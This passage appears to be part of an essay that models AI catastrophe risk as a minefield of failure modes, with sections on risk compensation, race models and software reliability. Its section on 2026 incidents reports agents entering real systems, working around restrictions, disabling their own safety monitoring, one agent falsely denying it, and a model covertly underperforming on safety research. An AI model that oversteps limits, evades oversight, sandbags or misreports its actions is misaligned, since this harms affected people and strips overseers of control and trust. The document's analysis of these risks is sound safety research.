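Unlike a failed software task, an irreversible catastrophe can't be retried, so people have to stop a danger before it gets that far. The 5 percent risk in the running example already accounts for the chance that they do, because a failure mode is a complete route to catastrophe. Suppose each of the 30 dangers has a 50 percent chance of starting to unfold, and people stop nine out of ten of those that start. Each danger then has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If people learned to stop 99 out of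 100, that chance would fall to 0.5 percent, and the chance of survival would rise from 21 to 86 percent.

Yudkowsky doubts that people can learn from failures with superintelligence. *AGI Ruin* defines a *critical try* as the use of an AI capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. An example is using an AI that can build something smarter than itself on computers it has broken into. Researchers have to align such a system correctly the first time. Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out how within a hundred years.

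The claim allows for learning from weaker systems, and *AGI Ruin* says that researchers can gather "all sorts of information" from them. It is uncertain how much of this information will apply to stronger systems. An AI has to be fairly capable to deceive its developers about its safety. If this deception appears about as early as the typical problem, about half of the problems of superintelligence will appear only after it. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict which problems were coming, reproduce them accurately and find solutions that still worked on the stronger system.

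In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano argued that experiments and trial and error will teach researchers a lot about alignment before any critical try. Carlsmith similarly argued in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that people can learn from any failure that doesn't end in catastrophe, and that they might even catch an AI trying to take over.

Both sides can therefore agree that there is a first critical try and that earlier experiments are useful. They disagree about how many problems will still be new at that first try. Suppose the first dangerous AI could go wrong in ten independent ways, each with a 20 percent chance of happening if researchers have had no practice with it and a 1 percent chance if they have.

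| Problems researchers can practise on | Chance that the first critical try succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Five of ten | 31% |
| Nine of ten | 73% |

Practice makes a huge difference in this example, but a single unfamiliar problem is enough to keep the risk above 20 percent.

An error can also disable the means of correcting it. In 1982, engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. They had made the lander's software replaceable so they could fix errors, but without contact they couldn't send another update. An AI that could resist changes to its goals or switch off its monitoring would create the same problem.

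An AI that tries to take over also has a first critical try, since it can't rehearse against the real world and people may shut it down if it fails. This is a good reason to expect some early attempts to fail. But if many AI systems make attempts over the years, humanity has to survive all of them, so people would need to get much better at preventing them after each one.

Experiments may not settle the dispute in time. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and expects the main disagreements to last until it is too late to change course. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

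### The incidents of 2026

There were many smaller failures in 2026 that people might learn from. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one case, an agent broke into an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

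*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models. The models were taking security tests and had been told that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration mistake gave them access to the real internet, and they entered real systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

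A second report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covers actions Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to United States government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal.

The triggers varied, but agents from several companies repeatedly carried on with their tasks past limits that people had expected them to respect. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that models from Meta and Google had entered real companies' systems during tests. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) adds that one of the agents falsely denied doing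 so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents look more like the results of a few shared causes than like thirty separate mines. All these companies train agents to complete tasks, and this training may reward agents for getting past obstacles. If so, one improvement in training could prevent many different incidents. But the same cause could also defeat several safeguards at once, since an agent that treats a security barrier as an obstacle may treat its monitor the same way.

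At least one failure was different because tests on an earlier model would have given no warning of it, which is the pattern that worries Yudkowsky. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and about 16 percent when it looked like research on making AI more capable. The problem was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

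The published cases are a biased sample because they include only what companies noticed and chose to disclose, and many come from tests, where companies watch closely. An agent that concealed its actions well would not appear among them. Nineteen cases are also too few to reliably estimate the share of unseen failure types, even with the Good-Turing method.

Several warnings also arrived late. The Medicare break-in happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia. It took two months for anyone to detect and report this, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The delay did little harm because the site had marked the tip as spam. But if AI advanced as fast as in Gan's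 model, people might already be using a much more dangerous system by the time they learned of a failure after such a delay.

It is harder to tell whether fixes worked. Anthropic's October report came after it disclosed the break-ins, but the false tip dates from July, so the report isn't evidence that a later fix failed. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removes an opportunity for such accidents but doesn't change the models' tendency to work around restrictions. OpenAI's record is less reassuring. The company described the two monitoring cases as recent, so its agents were still overstepping limits after months of incidents and two pauses in training.

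### Why surviving so far is weak evidence of safety

None of these incidents came close to killing everyone, and AI has caused no global catastrophe in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. But a short record rules out only extremely high risks, as the Space Shuttle's early run of safe flights showed. If the risk of a catastrophe had been 10 percent a year, there would still have been a 66 percent chance of four years without one. Even at 50 percent a year, the chance would have been 6 percent.

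The record also comes from weaker systems, so it is poor evidence about superintelligence. We would expect years without serious incidents both from systems with safe goals and from dangerous systems that were waiting for an opportunity to act.

Survival is somewhat better evidence about human competence. In the earlier example, humanity is equally likely to live in a careful world, where each of the 30 failure modes has a 0.5 percent chance of happening, or in one where each has a 9.5 percent chance. Getting past five of them raises the chance that humanity lives in the careful world from 50 to 62 percent, and the chance of surviving the other 25 from 48 to 58 percent. This is useful to know, but it is far from proof that people are handling the transition well.

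A selection effect also weakens the evidence from our survival so far. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, even if it was careless and lucky. Smaller disasters leave survivors, who would know if AI had killed a hundred thousand people. The absence of such disasters is therefore better evidence that we are safe, but only from dangers that usually cause smaller disasters first.

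## How much marking known failure modes improves the odds

People can learn about a new failure mode from any failure they survive, and researchers can find others without waiting for an accident. The benefit of marking these dangers depends on how large they are and whether people then avoid them. For now, we assume that removing one danger doesn't change how people treat the rest.

### Removing mines one at a time

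The running example has 30 independent failure modes with a 5 percent chance each.

| Failure modes removed | Chance of survival | Gain from removing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.5% | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 36% | 1.9 points |
| 15 | 46% | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 60% | 3.2 points |
| 29 | 95% | 5 points |

Each removal multiplies the chance of survival by 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, so the gain in percentage points is larger when that chance is already higher.

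In the same thousand worlds, removing a mine saves only those that would have stepped on it and avoided all the others. If there are 29 other mines, they destroy 774 worlds anyway, so removing this one saves about 11, which is 5 percent of the remaining 226. Removing the last mine saves all 50 worlds that would have stepped on it.

Work on one danger is therefore worth more if other people are dealing with the rest. If 29 teams each remove one mine, together they raise the chance of survival by about 74 percentage points. Multiplying the first team's gain by 29 would give only 33 points.

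By Gowers's calculation, even the first team's 1.1 points would be worth about 90 million lives.

### Ord on combining risks

In *The Precipice*, Ord says that we can usually measure the importance of an existential risk by how much it contributes to the total. That contribution also depends on the other risks. Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, uses two risks to show why. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving the first and a 99 percent chance of surviving the second, slightly raising the first chance adds 10 percent more to the overall chance of survival than raising the second by the same amount. If the chance of surviving the first is only 80 percent, the difference is 24 percent. Elga agrees with the point, made in an appendix to Ord's book, that this effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero.

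The rising returns in the table make little difference on Ord's estimates, which put the total risk at 1 in 6 and the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. If the risks are independent, removing the AI risk would raise the chance of survival from 83.3 to 92.6 percent. The gain is 9.3 percentage points, compared with 10 if AI were the only danger. The rising returns therefore matter mainly to people who think the total risk is high.

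Ord also proposes that if we have no idea which risks are easier to reduce, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to their contributions to the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice*, a post by four readers of the book, praises Ord's mathematics of combined risks but objects that this rule rests on a conjecture nobody had proved. The post also says that some risks are clearly easier to reduce than others. It suggests that engineered pandemics may be easier to deal with than unaligned AI, because scientists understand them better.

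Ord's rule works when the total risk is small and each doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same fraction of it. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, assume instead that every dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount. If s is the chance of surviving a risk and a is the amount that a dollar adds, the dollar multiplies overall survival by

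1 + a ÷ s

so the next dollar should go wherever s ÷ a is lowest. For example, suppose humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the 4 to 9 gives an overall chance of 3.6 percent, while raising the 40 to 80 gives only 3.2 percent.

Elga and colleagues asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. The participants correctly gave more money to risks that were cheaper to reduce, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. They made the same mistake when the instructions emphasised survival instead of disaster. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one.

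Spreading money evenly would do no harm in the running example, because every mine carries the same risk. Halving the risk from two mines raises the chance of survival to 22.6 percent, and so does removing one.

### When a few dangers are much larger

Suppose that one failure mode accounts for half of the cumulative hazard. H is 1.54 in the running example, so this failure mode contributes 0.77, a 54 percent chance of happening. The other 29 have a 2.6 percent chance each. Removing the largest failure mode raises survival from 21.5 to 46 percent, the same as removing 15 of the 30 when all are equally likely. Removing 15 of the smaller ones raises it only to 32 percent.

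A 54 percent danger is not a small risk, but the same pattern holds when the hazard is spread more gradually. Suppose each failure mode carries 80 percent as much hazard as the one before it. The largest then has a 27 percent chance of happening, the tenth about 4 percent and the thirtieth about 0.05 percent. Removing the five largest raises the chance of survival to 60 percent, while removing the twenty smallest raises it only to 25 percent.

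The number of dangers that researchers have dealt with is therefore a poor measure of progress. It could even be misleading, because dangers that cause frequent small accidents are the easiest to study, and they may not be the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

### From marking to avoiding

Marking a mine helps only if people then stay off it. Let c be the share of the cumulative hazard that comes from listed failure modes, and let e be the share of that listed hazard that people avoid. They avoid ceH in total, which leaves H − ceH, so the chance of survival is

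S = exp(−H(1 − ce))

Here exp(x) means 2.718 to the power of x, since e now stands for the share avoided.

With the running example's H of 1.54, the formula gives these chances of survival:

| Share of hazard listed | Half avoided | 80 percent avoided | All avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 27% | 31% | 34% |
| 60 percent | 34% | 45% | 54% |
| 90 percent | 43% | 65% | 86% |

If the list covers 60 percent of the hazard and people avoid 80 percent of that, humanity has a 45 percent chance of survival, more than twice its original chance. Even if people avoided every listed danger, the chance would be only 54 percent, because the unlisted dangers would remain.

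An e of 0.8 could mean that people reduce every listed danger by 80 percent. It could also mean that five developers create equal amounts of hazard, and four avoid everything on the list while the fifth ignores it. In that case, better research on the listed dangers would not help unless it persuaded the fifth developer or made precautions cheaper.

Both shares measure hazard, not the number of listed dangers. If companies deal with 24 of 30 listed dangers but skip the six largest because they are the most expensive to fix, e may be far below 0.8.

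If 60 percent of the hazard is listed (c = 0.6) and 80 percent of the listed hazard is avoided (e = 0.8), listing another 10 percent of the hazard would raise the chance of survival from 45 to 51 percent. Raising the share avoided by 10 points instead would raise it to 49 percent. An extra point raises survival more when it is added to the smaller share, though it may also be harder to gain. A 90 percent chance of survival requires c times e to be about 0.93, so each share must be at least that high.

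Nobody can measure c directly. On the early Space Shuttle, the total risk was about five times the known risk, which corresponds to a c of 0.2. If lists of AI dangers were equally incomplete, avoiding everything on them would raise the chance of survival to only 29 percent.

### Work on a shared cause

Some measures reduce even dangers that nobody has listed. For instance, better security or more careful managers might make many kinds of failure less likely. Suppose such measures removed 30 percent of both the listed and the unlisted hazard, and people then avoided 80 percent of the listed hazard that remained. If 60 percent of the hazard were on the list, the chance of survival would be 57 percent, which is higher than if people avoided every listed danger but did nothing about the rest.

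The example of the careful and careless worlds shows how much it can help to improve a shared cause. If the two worlds are equally likely, humanity has a 46 percent chance of survival. Raising the chance of the careful world from 50 to 60 percent raises survival to 54 percent. Removing one failure mode adds only half a percentage point, and people would have to remove about twelve to match that gain.

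This gain requires people to become more careful. Discovering that they had been careful all along would raise their estimate of survival without reducing the danger. The gain is also much harder to check than a fix to a particular flaw. A team can often test whether a flaw is gone, but nobody can easily tell whether a reform has made the careful world ten percentage points more likely.

Ord distinguishes existential risks from risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. His main example is a war between great powers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, such a war effectively adds more than a percentage point to this century's existential risk. Ord estimates that nuclear war as a direct cause adds about a tenth of a point. On these figures, preventing war between great powers would reduce existential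 risk far more than dealing with nuclear war alone.

Such work also doesn't require a complete list of dangers. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's view that humanity doesn't need to foresee every risk now, as long as it becomes able to manage new ones as they appear.

*A critique of The Precipice* goes further and recommends investing first in resilience, such as protected supplies of food, water, medicine and energy, and only then in reducing particular risks. It argues that nobody can estimate the chances of unprecedented events reliably enough to plan around them. Resilience would help the survivors of a disaster whatever its cause, but it would do much less if a superintelligence were still trying to kill them.

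### Rare faults in software

*Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* describes a situation much like the minefield. After a company releases a program, each remaining error has only a low chance of causing a failure, but together the errors often cause a significant number of failures. According to the paper's model, testing would probably have to continue for more than half of a system's useful life to find even a third of the errors.

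A third of the errors can account for nearly all of the hazard. In 1984, Edward Adams published a study of design faults in IBM products and found that most of the faults very rarely caused failures. Most of the benefit of repairing faults in advance came from fixing the relatively few that caused frequent failures, and these turned up early in a product's life.

Suppose a program has 100 faults. Ten of them each cause a failure once a year, and the other 90 each cause one every thousand years. Repairing the first ten prevents 99 percent of the failures, even though it removes only a tenth of the faults.

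Adams also concluded that typical customers should not rush to install every repair, because repairs cost money and sometimes introduce new faults. For most faults that appeared only after hundreds of months of use, it was better to wait until they caused a problem before repairing them. Waiting is sensible for an office computer, but it doesn't work for a fault whose first failure is fatal.

Testing also can't find the rarest faults. Ladkin (2005) says that even the best statistical testing finds only faults that cause a failure at least once in about 100,000 hours of operation, or 11 years of continuous use. Ladkin also repeats a warning from Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini that testing can't make engineers confident that a program fails less than once in a million hours unless they were already that confident before they started.

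### How much danger can remain after long use

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a limit on the danger from faults that testing has missed. Calculating this limit requires an estimate of how many faults a program had at the start, but not of how often each one causes a failure. They assume that people use the program in the same way throughout, that engineers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that a repair doesn't affect the other faults.

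The limit follows in four steps, where e is once again 2.718:

1. If a fault causes failures at a rate of λ a year, the chance that it causes none in T years, and so is still there, is e^(−λT).
2. A fault adds to future danger only if it is still there. Its expected contribution after T years is therefore λe^(−λT).
3. This is small if λ is very high, because engineers have almost certainly found the fault by then. It is also small if λ is very low, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. The contribution is greatest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT).
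4. N faults together can therefore contribute at most N/(eT).

If a program starts with 30 faults, the expected failure rate after ten years is at most 30 ÷ 27.18, or about 1.1 failures a year. After a hundred years it is at most about 0.11. Doubling the period of use halves the limit. Bishop (2002) derives a similar limit for separate tests. After 10,000 tests, a program that began with 30 faults has at most about a 0.11 percent chance of failing the next one. Engineers can calculate these limits before they run any tests.

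The true rate is usually lower, because it could reach the limit only if all the faults had the same failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cite research suggesting that the rates roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few faults cause failures far more often than the typical fault does. In their original paper, they calculated that if the rates were spread evenly over five orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, the limit would be about four times the true rate.

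Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with several sets of data. In one experiment, three versions of a program contained 31 different faults in total. Most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum, and a faulty repair caused the one that fell far short. The limit also roughly fitted the records of a telephone switching system over the long run, although failures increased when customers installed the system at new sites and used it in new ways.

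These tests somewhat favored the theory because Bishop and Bloomfield already knew the number of faults in the experiment. For the telephone system, they assumed there were 50 percent more faults than engineers had found. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

Bishop and Bloomfield note that when people start using a program in a completely new way, the period of use effectively resets to zero for any faults that only the new use can expose. The same may happen with each more capable AI model.

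### Why people have to survive the failures

The limit depends on repairs, and engineers learn what to repair from failures. Suppose a program has 30 faults that each cause a failure about once in ten years. At first it fails about three times a year. After 30 years of prompt repairs, the expected rate is 0.15 a year, well below the limit of 0.37. By then, about 28 or 29 of the faults have each caused a failure.

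If every failure destroyed the world, nobody would be left to make the first repair. The chance of surviving one year would be 5 percent, and a world that did survive would still face the same rate of three failures a year.

AI failures may fall between these extremes. Suppose 1 percent of the failures in the 30-fault example are fatal and people can learn from the rest. If they repair each fault after its first failure, they have a 75 percent chance of surviving 30 years. The chance falls to 50 percent if they repair each fault only after its third failure, and to 41 percent if they never repair any.

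## Why marking one failure mode can change the others

Guarding against one failure mode can make the others more or less likely, whereas marking a mine leaves the other mines where they are. Developers who feel safer may take more risks, and an AI that people have stopped from causing harm in one way may cause it in another.

### Safer steps, but more of them

Suppose developers take a series of risky steps, such as training stronger models or giving AI agents access to more computers, and marking a failure mode removes 20 percent of the hazard from each step. If developers then feel confident enough to take 25 percent more steps, the total hazard is unchanged, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

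In the running example, removing 20 percent of the hazard raises the chance of survival from 21 to 29 percent if developers take no extra steps. The chance is 26 percent if they take 10 percent more steps, and 16 percent if they take 50 percent more, which is worse than if nobody had marked anything.

Researchers call this response *risk compensation*. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of American rules that required seat belts and other safety devices in cars. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the devices, but Peltzman found no overall reduction in deaths. The data suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died, as one would expect if drivers who felt safer drove less carefully. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls that he asked a research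 assistant to estimate how many lives the rules had saved, and the assistant couldn't find any benefit.

Later studies found much less compensation. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the devices' direct protection was far larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or none. According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests have found some compensation, but they used aggregate data, which makes it hard to tell how individual drivers responded. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people stood closer to someone who wore a mask, but *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* describes the compensation as "at best partial".

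So safety measures usually help, though sometimes by less than engineers expect. AI developers might compensate more than drivers do, because a reckless driver may die in the crash, while an AI company bears only part of the harm from a global catastrophe and may gain a lot by moving faster. In Peltzman's data, too, the extra deaths were among pedestrians, whose safety mattered less to drivers than their own.

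Competition can make compensation worse. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that race to use a dangerous technology and can choose between more powerful and safer versions of it. Suppose a state chooses the safer version because it has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 20 percent for the powerful one. If researchers cut the powerful version's risk to 8 percent, the state may switch to it, which raises the risk of disaster from 2 to 8 percent. Everyone is safer than at the start only once the powerful version's risk falls below 2 percent. Safety research is more likely to help when the states are very hostile to each other, because they are then more willing to use the powerful version even without the research.

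### What a warning tells rivals

Information can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e now stands for the enmity between the teams.

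Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2, and e is 1, which means each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, each team has an even chance of winning. If one team lowered its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by half a point. But the risk of disaster would also rise by half a point, because the team would have won half the time anyway. Neither team gains by lowering its safety, so both choose complete safety.

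If the teams know each other's capabilities, a team that is close behind can threaten to overtake the leader by taking less care. The leader then has to take less care too. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | µ = 2, enmity 1 | µ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
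| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns. But when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, as in the last column, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities as well as their own than to know only their own.

Later work on races suggests that the effect of information depends on what the teams learn. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager) finds that states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but more if they learn that they are close. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), however, players chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds, and falling behind led them to take more risks.

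These results concern knowledge of rivals' capabilities rather than dangers, but a warning can reveal both. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and started a project to help defenders fix them. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model that could find them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

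*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. The warning leads defenders to take precautions, but a rival may infer from it that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. Labs with a valuable lead lose the most when rivals speed up, so they keep quiet more often.

In a numerical example, 18 percent of the more advanced labs that find a danger publish a warning, compared with 28 percent of the less advanced labs that find one. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. The precautions still reduce risk slightly more than the extra speed increases it. Larger rewards for publishing would produce more warnings, but if the rewards were large enough, the rival would speed up after every warning and the total risk would rise.

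In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if labs get no outside reward for publishing them. A lab pays for the warning and loses part of its lead, so it will publish only if the warning makes an accident less likely. This would not hold if the precautions mainly protected the lab's own users while the faster race endangered everyone else.

The effect of a warning also depends on who hears it. When labs in the example can report to defenders confidentially as well as in public, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and accident risk falls more than six times as much as it does with public reporting alone. Karnofsky's proposal to alert others about the mines may therefore work better if some details go only to people who can protect against them.

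Public records don't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans. But Ding cites another case in which OpenAI heard rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and began a targeted effort on it within days.

### When an AI finds another route

An AI system pursuing a goal can also respond when people block one way of reaching it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if designers penalise the option an AI ranks highest, the AI may next choose the most similar option that avoids the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that this option may be just as dangerous.

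Suppose a company tells an AI to minimise customer complaints, and the AI deletes them. If the company forbids this, the AI might make the complaint form hard to find. A list of failures would show two separate problems, but both come from the same badly chosen goal.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an AI has a harmful goal and could achieve it by any of ten routes. If it picks one at random, each route has a 5 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. If the routes were ten independent mines, the total risk would be 40 percent, and blocking nine would reduce it to 5 percent. But if the AI can always switch to any route still open, the risk stays at 50 percent until people block all ten.

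Blocking one route makes the AI more likely to use another, so the routes can't be treated as independent accidents. People who want to misuse AI can also switch routes. Blocking routes may still help if the remaining ones are harder. If the AI would succeed only one time in five by the last route, blocking the other nine would reduce the risk to 10 percent. But correcting the AI's goal would remove the danger from all ten, including any that researchers hadn't found.

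It is uncertain how far this applies to current AI systems. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) that the misalignment of these systems is "bounded". In his view, they may do a task badly or break rules to finish it, but they rarely pretend to do it while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If he is right, a blocked AI will usually look for another shortcut to finishing the same task, and a second AI can monitor it with little risk that the two will collude.

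Barak accepts that this could change as models become more capable. The agents that worked around restrictions in 2026 mostly fit the description. GPT-6 Astra's secretly poor work on safety research fits less well, because the model seems to have held back on a task it had doubts about while appearing to do it.

### Remedies that increase other dangers

Safety measures against one failure mode can also make others more likely. Barak contrasts measures that increase control over AI with measures that distribute it more widely. Restricting access to the best models makes misuse harder but a seizure of power easier, while wide access and more transparency have the opposite effects.

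Suppose catastrophic misuse has a 10 percent chance of happening, a permanent seizure of power has a 5 percent chance, and the two are independent. The chance of avoiding both is 85.5 percent. If restrictions halve the risk of misuse, as intended, but raise the risk of a seizure of power to 12 percent, the chance of avoiding both falls to 83.6 percent.

Barak thinks that if the transition goes badly, the most likely reason is a combination of such problems, which he calls a "hot mess". In one of his scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The American government panics and stops the general release of new models, so only AI companies and national security agencies can use the best ones. As rumours spread about these secret systems, China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and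 is tempted to strike first.

A pause could have similar side effects. If companies stop training new models but keep selling the old ones, they may compete harder for customers before the pause ends. If a pause bans research only above a threshold, countries may race to get as close to that threshold as possible. A pause could also protect today's leading companies from new competitors. Barak still considers a verified pause worth studying, mainly because it would give safety research time to catch up.

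Some measures involve less of a trade-off. Better technical safety would make AI less likely to escape control and more trustworthy for courts, legislators and journalists who need it to oversee the government. Barak prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. He favours distributing AI widely for cybersecurity because he expects it to help defenders more than attackers, but he is less sure about biological weapons. OpenAI benefits commercially from wide distribution, though Barak wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

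### Postponing failure until AI is more powerful

Preventing small failures might make a later one worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. If the climber asks for chalk when they are four feet up, giving it to them would be a mistake, because a better grip would only help them climb higher. A fall that would have broken a few bones might then kill them.

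The argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will certainly have a serious safety failure, such as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

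It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the premises look reasonable but the conclusion looks absurd. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. For example, sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later.

An optimist can deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and equipment and gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. AI could help with safety, but even if its power to protect and its power to harm were balanced on average, both would fluctuate, and a single moment when the power to harm was greater could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

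This reply is strongest if the danger lasts forever, because failure is certain only if the cumulative hazard H grows without limit. If the transition eventually reaches lasting safety, a measure that keeps postponing failure may do so for long enough that humanity survives.

A small chance of avoiding failure does not defeat the argument, though. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a billion. If a safety measure is equally likely to prevent failure altogether or to postpone it, the expected number of deaths rises from 10,000 to 500 million.

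But that calculation assumes that the early failure would be the last. If people kept developing AI after 10,000 deaths, the disaster that killed a billion might happen anyway. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously the right thing to do, even though the first attack will then be on the town, which is worse. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

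The argument therefore depends on how people would react to a small disaster. Suppose humanity has a 40 percent chance of surviving the transition if an early disaster frightens people into being careful, and a 30 percent chance otherwise. A measure that prevents only the early disaster then lowers the chance of survival by ten percentage points. A measure that also makes later AI much safer could still raise that chance.

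Another response is to reduce the damage from failures instead of preventing them. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such measures could keep up with the growing power of AI. They also point out that AI that seems safe may attract more investment and so become dangerous sooner. This is risk compensation by investors, and as with drivers, it might offset only part of the safety gain.

### When evidence of danger slows everyone

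A warning can also make competitors slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time while safety improves at a fixed rate. If AI capabilities get ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, they race. When it is high, holding back is stable and mutual racing is not. In between, either pattern can last. The companies can slow down without a government forcing them to, because each wants to protect its future profits.

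In this model, companies that are racing can switch to mutual restraint when they see evidence that AI is more dangerous than they thought. Convincing them that a danger is smaller than they thought can turn restraint into a race, although faster progress in safety also makes restraint easier to sustain.

Openness about capabilities helps here, whereas it usually increased the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other afterwards. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching each other, so if one breaks away, the other can react before the gap becomes large. Companies find it harder to trust each other when they can't see clearly what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop too, and poor monitoring can leave each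 waiting for the other to give in.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 after incidents with its own systems. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

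Evidence of danger therefore slowed the company that had the incidents, and the company had better protection after the pauses. The effect on its competitors is less clear. After Amodei called for pacing in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop the tools for it. On 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

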